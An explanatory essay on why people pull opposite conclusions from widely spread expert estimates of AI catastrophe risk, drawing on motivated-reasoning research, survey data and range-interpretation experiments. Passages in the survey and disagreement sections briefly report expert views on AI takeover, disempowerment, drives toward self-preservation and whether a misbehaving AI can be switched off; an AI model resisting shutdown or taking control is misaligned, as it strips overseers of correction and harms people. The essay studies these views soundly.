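# How Audiences Read Wide Expert Disagreement About the Risk of Advanced AI

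## What does it mean to read expert disagreement selectively?

Reading expert disagreement selectively means treating one part of the range of expert opinion, usually the low or high end, as though it represented the whole. This matters in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence because researchers, forecasters and company heads put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe anywhere from near zero to near certainty. People in the field informally call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", but they use the term for different outcomes and different dates.

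Suppose that ten experts each estimate the probability that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100, and that their answers (invented here for illustration) are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 15, 40 and 90 percent. Ruth, who already thinks the danger is overblown, notices that seven of the ten answers are below 10 percent and two are at 1 percent. She concludes that experts see little danger. Martin, who has worried about AI for years, notices the answers of 40 and 90 percent and the average of 17 percent. He concludes that experts see great danger. Both report the figures accurately, but each notices only those that support what they already believed.

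Their conclusions also include the words "little" and "great", which the list does not. A 5 percent chance is small compared with a certainty but appalling as the chance that a plane will crash. So Ruth and Martin could agree on the number that best sums up the experts and still describe it in opposite terms.

### Estimates, ranges and distributions

A probability estimate is one person's judgment of how likely something is. An expert who says 5 percent means, roughly, that if she gave that number on many questions, the event would happen in about one case out of twenty. The number means little unless the question specifies an outcome and a date. The outcome can be very specific. In the surveys for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, not for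 knowledge of the subject) about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, first from any source and then as a direct result of AI.

For many of its questions, the institute also asked people to consider particular scenarios of AI progress. Their answers are conditional estimates, meaning probabilities that assume the scenario happens. Someone might give 10 percent if progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow, and think that rapid progress has a one-in-three chance, which makes her overall estimate 4 percent. A reader could accurately quote her as saying either 10 or 4 percent, but only the 4 percent answers the question most people have in mind.

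The range of the ten invented answers is 1 to 90 percent, the lowest value and the highest. Someone who knows only the range knows nothing about how common the values in between are. Ten experts who answered 1, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85 and 90 percent would produce the same range, and nine of them would think the catastrophe more likely than not. To tell the two groups apart a reader needs the distribution, that is, how many experts gave each value. ("Distribution" can also refer to a single expert, and then it means how likely she thinks each value is.)

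Most readers see only a summary of the experts' answers, and the two common summaries can be far apart. The median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, is 5 percent here. The mean, the sum divided by the number of experts, is 17 percent, and eight of the ten experts are below it. Much of that gap comes from one expert, who answered 90 percent. Without that answer, the mean drops to about 9 percent and the median stays at 5. The median can mislead too, because it would still be 5 percent if that expert had answered 9. A reader who knew only the median could not tell whether anyone in the group expected disaster.

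A list of ten numbers also leaves out how unsure each expert is about her own best guess. Two of the invented experts gave 5 percent. If asked, one might say that a good argument could move her anywhere between 1 and 30 percent, while the other might refuse to go outside 4 to 6. This uncertainty within an expert differs from disagreement between experts, which is the difference among their best guesses. Either can exist without the other. For example, ten experts could all answer 20 percent and all admit to being very unsure.

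*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The questions were mostly about quantities and dates, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use by 2030 (the median expert expected 7 percent). Uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variation, so a table of everyone's best guess on such questions would leave out about half of the spread. It is less clear whether the split is similar for questions about catastrophe, since being unsure about a probability of extinction is different from being unsure about a percentage of electricity.

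When experts disagree with each other, a reader can choose which of them to believe. Ruth can dismiss the expert at 90 percent as a crank, and Martin can dismiss the two at 1 percent on the grounds that they work for AI companies. When the uncertainty is within one expert's estimate, a reader can still quote only the bottom or the top of her range.

### What readers bring with them

Ruth and Martin each had a prior belief, meaning what they thought about the risk before seeing the estimates. The standard reference on how prior beliefs affect the reading of mixed evidence is an experiment reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). It involved 48 Stanford students, half of them firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student was given two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and one concluding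 that it does not. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by about 3 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents preferred the other study by about 2 points. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so the quality of the methods cannot explain the difference. Afterwards, students on both sides reported holding their original view more strongly.

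The difference in ratings is called biased assimilation, which means judging evidence stronger when it agrees with one's view and weaker when it does not. That part of the experiment has held up very well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got almost the same gaps in the ratings. The claim that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart has held up badly. The 1979 experiment had no control group, and it relied on students' own reports of how far their views had moved. Later researchers who measured views before and after found no such polarization. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents either moved towards the evidence they had seen or did not move.

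Motivated reasoning is a narrower idea, though people often use the term too loosely. It is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Most later work starts from the account that the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted any wish about how a piece of reasoning turns out as a motive, and she separated the wish to be accurate, whatever the answer, from the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People with the second kind of wish still try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, but the wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind while they build it. Because the case looks sound to them, they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, called an "illusion of objectivity".

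Selective reading has limits. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Those who expected to play against him in a later game rated him lower than those who expected to be his partner, and attributed more of his score to luck. But even the future opponents rated him better than average, because they could find no reasonable way to deny his ability. Kunda interprets the death penalty study similarly. When the students had seen only a study's result, both sides shifted towards it. Their views diverged only after they received details of the method and a list of criticisms. She argues that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it.

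A wide spread of expert estimates lends itself to selective reading. From the ten invented answers, a reader could easily build a respectable case for "about 3 percent" or "about 20 percent", though not for the claim that the experts agree on zero. In their review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note that motivated reasoning seems strongest where information is ambiguous and easy to bend. They say it can affect what people look at, what they remember and how they judge it. With AI estimates, a reader might follow only the forecasters they agree with, or judge the 90 percent expert's track record unconvincing. The evidence is clearest for judgment. The average effect on memory is small and varies a good deal between studies.

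In several experiments, people thought an event was more likely when they wanted it to happen. Kunda also suggests that the wish may have changed what the number meant to them rather than the number itself. Someone who wants an event to happen may hear 60 percent as "quite likely", while someone who doesn't may hear it as "only slightly likely". If that is right, Ruth and Martin could agree on every figure and still disagree about what the figures mean.

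### Wanting something and believing it

So far Ruth might be reading selectively for either of two reasons. She may want AI to be safe, or she may already believe that it is. Both would lead her to the low end of the list, and an observer who sees only what she quotes cannot tell which it was. Hutmacher and colleagues treat this as one of the main unsolved problems in the field, since what people want to be true is very often also what they think is true. Kunda conceded the point about the death penalty study itself. The students may have been defending a view they cherished, or the study that contradicted them may just have seemed less plausible, given everything else they thought they knew. (Whether the second of these is even a mistake is a further question. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to look hard at evidence against it.)

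Researchers have tried to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. In a 1987 study, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, heavy and light drinkers were equally convinced, although men had presumably picked up the same general beliefs about caffeine. Readers were more skeptical when they stood to lose if the article was true, which a wish would explain and a shared prior belief would not.

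Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, tested this more directly in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, and their judgments served as an impartial benchmark for those of participants who knew it. The studies also measured beliefs, such as whether participants thought a policy worked, separately from preferences, such as whether they supported it. Beliefs and preferences each biased the judgments independently. This is probably the best evidence that both biases are real, though Hutmacher and colleagues point out that asking about beliefs and preferences separately may not fully distinguish them, because each can shape the other.

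What people believe about AI risk often differs from what they want, more so than on many political topics. Hardly anyone who expects a catastrophe wants one. Martin may have children, may hope that AI will cure diseases, and may be miserable about his own p(doom). The high estimates he picks from the list fit his belief but go against his hopes, so wishful thinking in the everyday sense cannot explain his choice. Ruth's case is harder to interpret because the estimates she expects are also the ones that comfort her.

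Martin's reasoning may still be motivated. Kunda's definition covers any wish about the outcome of the reasoning, and many such wishes don't involve wanting people to die. He may have warned his friends for years and not want to look foolish, or he may have changed careers because of the risk. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that the best predictor of motivated reasoning is how central a view is to a person's identity, and being the one who saw the danger coming can be quite central. But nobody can infer such a motive just because a pessimist quoted a high number, any more than they can infer from Ruth's low number that she owns shares in an AI company.

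### Opposite decisions from the same list

Suppose Ruth and Martin sit on a committee that is considering a costly licensing law for AI developers, and both think the law is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. Ruth takes the median expert estimate, 5 percent, and votes against. Martin takes the mean, 17 percent, and votes in favour. They have the same evidence and the same standard for acting on it, and both figures are accurate. Both would have voted for the law if the threshold had been 2 percent, and against it if the threshold had been 50 percent. Selective reading changes a decision when the threshold for acting lies between the numbers that the two sides pick, and expert estimates of AI risk vary so widely that those numbers can be far apart.

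Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded from results of this kind that if opposed people can each find support in the same evidence, research will often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate". Guess and Coppock give some reason to doubt this. In their three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, they found no group whose views moved in the opposite direction to the information. But much of that information pointed clearly in one direction, unlike a list that runs from 1 to 90 percent. With such a list, the committee has to decide which number to act on before the evidence can change anyone's mind.

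## How far apart are expert estimates of AI risk, and why?

The ten invented answers ranged from 1 to 90 percent, and real ones extend further in both directions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, says 99 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes both men but gives LeCun's figure as below 1 percent, so the reported upper limits for one person's estimate can differ by a factor of 100.

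Estimates in the middle of the range often sound alike but mean different things. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on finding flaws in its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at about one in ten, as part of a total of one in six from all causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* presents Ord's total as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but he was estimating existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which for him includes some futures in which people survive, such as a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, usually says there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out, but he told an interviewer in 2025 that this was just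 a gut feeling.

A list of quotations gives the range of estimates but not their distribution. The people quoted volunteered their numbers, so finding out how many of their colleagues would agree requires surveys.

### The main surveys

The oldest source here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimate and debate threats to humanity. A year later AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2,778 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey from University College London that deliberately avoided probabilities.

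Three sources are more recent. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled the people who were coming. The Forecasting Research Institute put questions about catastrophe to its monthly expert panel in May and June. The results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and answer again, also came out in June. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the main results. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from those results.

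| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | – |
| Same | Same | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% | – |
| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date, or 100 years | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 14% to 19% |
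| O'Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most about AI | No date | Not a probability: 3.4% named existential risk | – |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | AI experts on its panel | AI directly kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |
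| MIT AI Risk Initiative, June 2026 | 272 experts | Catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks | Five years | No overall figure: 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more | – |

The medians in the table run from 0.38 to 25 percent, but the answers within each survey are much further apart. The 2023 researchers' answers to the main extinction question ran from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of 241 AI models. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The 59 summit attendees' answers ran from 5 to 95 percent.

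### One survey, four questions

The 2023 survey is old for this field, but it best shows how wording affects answers, because its designers deliberately varied the wording. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist, then divide 100 percent probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

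| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

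In every row the mean is well above the median, as in the invented list, because a minority of the answers are very high. Someone could therefore accurately report this one survey as 5, 9, 14, 16 or 19 percent. Another popular summary is that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues sometimes write "greater than 10%" instead. That can't be right for the 51 percent figure, which comes from the question about control, because the median answer to that question was exactly 10 percent and no more than half of a group can be above its median.

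The first two rows are also inconsistent as probabilities. If people lose control of an AI and it causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher answers, as also happened in 2022. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the event easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Researchers asked to name the year by which it had a 50 percent chance of arriving put that point about 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

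Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the researchers' estimates of extinction risk barely changed, while their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The median answer to the main extinction question stayed at 5 percent, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results were still coming soon, so the 2023 numbers miss about three years of progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That may well reflect higher estimates of the risk, but someone who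 puts the risk at 2 percent can favour a slowdown, and someone who puts it at 20 percent can oppose one.

### Different events, dates and conditions

A good deal of the spread between surveys comes from the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how much, because one group of people answered all of them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert's answers were these:

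| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Martin could quote 62 percent as the panel's view of serious harm from AI, and Ruth could quote 0.08 percent.

The 2 and the 10 are both conditional estimates. The panel's overall estimate for 2100 presumably lies between them, depending on how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier round, the average panel member expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid and 28 percent to say it had been slow. That leaves about half for a middle scenario, for which the institute's summary of the catastrophe forecasts has no figure.

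The outcome being estimated matters at least as much as the condition. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 12 percent for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and 3 percent for extinction. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has put the chance that AI takes control from humans within ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9 percent chance of extinction. A list of p(doom)s could give either figure as his.

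The Delphi study uses "catastrophe" for much smaller events: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. The financial threshold is lower still, to judge by cybercrime. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to it in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that the yearly figure will be $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Such a low threshold makes it easier to see how 18 of 24 risks could reach 10 percent within five years. The Delphi figures are also conditional on nobody doing anything new to reduce the risks. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, 5 of the 24 stay above 10 percent.

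The summit question was about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. Attendees were surely thinking mostly of AI, but other causes account for some of their estimates. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI. Summit attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if people as they exist today are gone. Another thought extinction less than 10 percent likely and disempowerment a significant danger, but was unsure that disempowerment would be bad. AI Impacts concedes a similar problem with its own survey. Nobody knows how much of the researchers' 5 percent is for literal extinction, and Grace suspects the share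 may be low.

Deadlines have affected estimates less than one might expect. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked about only the next 100 years gave the same median as those given no time limit, and a mean only about two percentage points lower. They may expect that anything this bad would happen within a century, or people who see only one version of a question may pay little attention to its deadline. A forecaster who gives estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 side by side has to make sure the probability doesn't fall at later dates, which may be why the panel's figures climb so steeply with time.

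The form in which people answer can also affect their estimates. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, put the question to college graduates as well. Some of the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave a percentage. If AI researchers respond the same way, their 5 percent might reflect a belief that the risk is tiny.

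AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001 percent and wanted a whole number would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many researchers also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere but the ones around 5 were confused. This seems right about the median. It is less convincing about the lowest answers, and Grace accepts that many of the zeros and ones may stand for small fractions of a percent.

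### Who answers

The highest figure in this literature comes from the audience of an event at Harvard, not from experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered a nearly identical version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their mean was 50.5 percent, compared with the researchers' 16.2 percent. The audience's question had an extra qualification, they chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did. Still, the most obvious difference is that they had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk.

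Expert samples can also be skewed by who is included. People who think AI is safe seldom work on AI safety, so a summit on existential security will include few of them. The summit's organizers acknowledge this limitation of their 25 percent median. The figure is useful for learning what people in that community believe, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

The 2023 survey has a much broader sample, but only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent,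 the same as the overall median. Respondents who had thought more about the subject are therefore unlikely to account for the overall median. The mean is more vulnerable to this bias because a few dozen very high answers can move it.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how varied and unsure their opinions are, and leaves no room for them to say that some other risk matters more. In their own survey, they instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. Malicious use came up in 10.6 percent of the answers, misuse in 9.9 percent and misinformation in 8.8 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for existential risk.

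The 3.4 percent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were separate categories, and another team might have merged some of them with existential risk. Merging all of them would give at most about 10 percent, since one answer could fall into several categories, and that total would still not be a probability. A researcher who sees misinformation every day may name it as her greatest worry and also think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction, so this result and the AI Impacts median can both be accurate for the same people.

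The response rate was lower than in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, about 4 percent of the 99,516 they invited.

### Disagreement that is left over

Experts would still disagree even if every survey asked the same question of a perfect sample, because people answering the same question within a single survey already do. To find out why, Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to think that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated.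 People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The two camps are not fully separate. In the same sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field's more contentious finding is that respondents who knew less about AI safety were also less worried. Among those with little knowledge of scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 percent agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the subject. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It is basic to most arguments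 for taking extinction from AI seriously, yet 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it.

The evidence that experts disagree because some are unfamiliar with safety concepts is fairly thin. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn the terms. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry more, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Reading a short passage, in most cases one warning about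 powerful technology, hardly changed respondents' views, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. In the AI Impacts data, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't, a difference too small to explain a range from 0 to 100 percent.

Expectations about how fast AI will advance probably explain more of the disagreement. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, a group of forecasters worried about AI and a group of skeptics estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Someone who expects this to take four centuries can think it dangerous and still give a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100.

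Part of the spread comes from individual experts' own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that this uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the variation on questions about AI progress and adoption. There is no such figure for catastrophe, but the long-run forecasts of the researchers surveyed in 2023 suggest that individual experts are also very unsure about it. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

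Events are unlikely to settle these disagreements soon. The panel's earliest forecasts are for 2030, and the median expert gives only a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe by then, even if progress is rapid. Reaching 2030 without one would therefore be little evidence for either camp.

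## How can two people see the same range and take different numbers from it?

Suppose a newspaper reports only that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1 and 25 percent. Ruth takes the experts' answer to be about 9 percent, and Martin takes it to be 17. Both readings are consistent with the report, because a range leaves the reader a lot to fill in. A reader can guess how the estimates are distributed within the range, decide which experts count, choose which question the number answers, or conclude that the experts don't know and go back to what she already thought. Most of the experiments study how readers guess the distribution.

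### Guessing the shape

Ruth gets 9 and Martin gets 17 because they assume the experts' answers are spread differently across the range. Ruth assumes that 1 percent is the most common answer and that fewer and fewer experts give each higher value, with hardly anyone at 25. This is a triangular distribution, whose mean is the sum of its lowest value, highest value and peak, divided by three, so she gets (1 + 25 + 1) ÷ 3 = 9 percent. Martin puts the peak at 25 and gets (1 + 25 + 25) ÷ 3 = 17. A reader who thinks every value is equally common gets the midpoint, 13.

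| Shape the reader pictures between 1 and 25 percent | Mean | Share of experts above 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle peaking at the low end | 9% | 39% |
| Flat | 13% | 63% |
| Triangle peaking in the middle | 13% | 72% |
| Triangle peaking at the high end | 17% | 86% |

On the licensing committee, where both of them set the threshold at 10 percent, Ruth's triangle alone is enough for a vote against the law. The two symmetrical shapes have the same mean, so readers can picture different spreads and still agree on the number, as long as neither spread leans to one side. Readers can also disagree about where the middle of the range is. A reader who thinks in ratios will put it at 5 percent rather than 13, because 5 is five times 1 and 25 is five times 5.

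Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how lay readers think the values in a numerical range are distributed, and found that their answers varied a lot. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something close to a normal distribution, a bell shape with most values near the middle. Adding a best estimate also made readers more likely to picture this shape, and a simple graph made their answers less varied. The results were similar for ranges of probabilities and ranges of outcomes, which is some reason to think they carry over to estimates of AI risk.

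The finding about numerical skill is less certain. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more likely to treat all values in the range as about equally likely. Someone who publishes only a range therefore can't predict which distribution numerate readers will assume.

Some readers ignore the shape of a range and take its top figure. The classic evidence comes from Eugene, Oregon, where 949 volunteers recruited through a newspaper advertisement each completed one of four surveys between 1993 and 1995. *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) summarizes the results. Respondents read a made-up news story in which officials announced an added cancer risk, such as one in a million. In some versions, the officials also said that the true figure could be as low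 as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. *Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1998) describes one of the surveys, which went to 280 residents, largely college students, and mostly concerned a chemical in drinking water.

About half of the Oregon respondents said they would believe that the highest number "is the correct one". People usually quote this result, but in the same research, only 14 percent of respondents put the community's risk at or above the top of the official range when they had to estimate it themselves. Respondents seem to find it easier to agree that the highest number is correct than to adopt it as their own estimate.

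The respondents' view of the source explains this lean towards the top better than wishful thinking does, because hardly anyone hopes that their drinking water causes cancer. Half agreed that the government announces an environmental issue only when the risk is high, and some doubted any range that started at zero. For someone who believes that officials play down danger, the top of an official range is a sensible guess.

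Johnson (2003), in *Further Notes on Public Response to Uncertainty in Risks and Science*, found that people living within a mile of a New Jersey factory also leaned towards the high end of the range, though many more of them answered "don't know" than the Oregon volunteers did. The 213 who replied were older than the Oregon volunteers (median age 49, against 20) and had less education, and in their version of the story industry supplied the numbers.

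A tendency that everybody shares would move Ruth and Martin in the same direction, so it separates them only if they trust the source to different degrees. Johnson found that attitude towards industry was a major factor in how people reacted. With AI, readers don't even agree about which way the source is biased. One person may hear a company head's 10 percent as a reluctant admission and adjust it upward, while another hears an advertisement for a powerful product and adjusts it downward.

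*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports the experimental work closest to the case of Ruth and Martin. In two studies, readers' motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they saw in an ambiguous range. *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory* (Pearson, 2018) uses a forecast of sea level rise to describe the direction of the effect. People who doubt climate change think the low values are more likely, while people who accept it move towards the high ones.

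The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy (measured skill with numbers) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), so it is unlikely that one side was just worse at reading ranges. The effect shrank when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which suggests that much of it came from readers supplying their own interpretation when none was given. If they had been rejecting an unwelcome figure, the explanation should not have helped much.

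It is harder to say whether wishful thinking shaped how Ruth filled in the range. If she already thought 3 percent was four times as likely as 20 percent, learning that the answer lies between 1 and 25 gives her no reason to change that ratio. Her triangle could just be her prior belief with the ends cut off. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a theoretical paper, shows that a speaker can do better with "around" than with "between" because "around" can convey the shape of a distribution, especially when listeners think about why the speaker chose it. By that reasoning, "around 5 percent" would leave Ruth and Martin less to fill in than "between 1 and 25".

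Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) raise the same problem for research on politically motivated reasoning in *Reasoning about climate change*. But prior belief is a weaker excuse for taking different numbers from a range of expert estimates. Ruth's opinion of AI is evidence about AI, at least to her, but it tells her very little about how many experts answered 3 percent, which she could find out by counting the answers.

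There seems to be no direct replication of the 2017 studies. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, found in two British samples, of 556 and 1,198 people, that prior attitudes to climate policies predicted how people judged invented data on whether such policies work, but those data were not ranges. The wider literature also has narrow samples. Kause, Bruine Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, reviewed 89 studies, of which seven used nationally representative samples, and most of the research took place in Europe or the United States. A range around a quantity such as sea level usually comes from one source, whereas a range of AI risk estimates comes from people who disagree with each other, so readers can also choose whom to believe.

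### Deciding which experts count

Among the ten invented experts, Ruth can dismiss the one at 90 percent and Martin the two at 1 percent. Ruth's exclusion lowers the mean by 8 points, while Martin's raises it by only 4, to 21 percent. When most estimates in a group are low and a few are very high, discarding the high ones changes the mean far more than discarding low ones. Martin's exclusion raises the median only from 5 to 6.5 percent.

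People discard evidence this way even when they have no side to defend. In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 people at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine moving to one of two areas. In one area, two studies disagreed about the risk of a nerve disease. In the other, the risk was known exactly, and the researchers adjusted it until the respondent had no preference between the areas. The final figure was the single risk that the respondent treated as equal to the two conflicting studies.

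Most answers were close to the midpoint, but a minority took the newer study's number and ignored the older one. When the first study found 110 cases per million and a later one found 240, 23 of 94 people gave 240 as the equivalent. When the order was reversed, 18 of 74 gave 110. So about a quarter chose the newer figure, whether it was higher or lower. When the studies were closer together, at 150 and 200 cases, only 12 of 97 people chose the newer figure when it was higher, and 6 of 82 when it was lower. In this experiment, a wider disagreement made people more likely to rely on one study, which is worrying for AI risk, where estimates are far apart.

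These answers may partly reflect caution. Someone who believes the risk is about 175 might still demand a better deal before accepting an area where scientists disagree. That could explain some of the answers of 240, but not those of 110.

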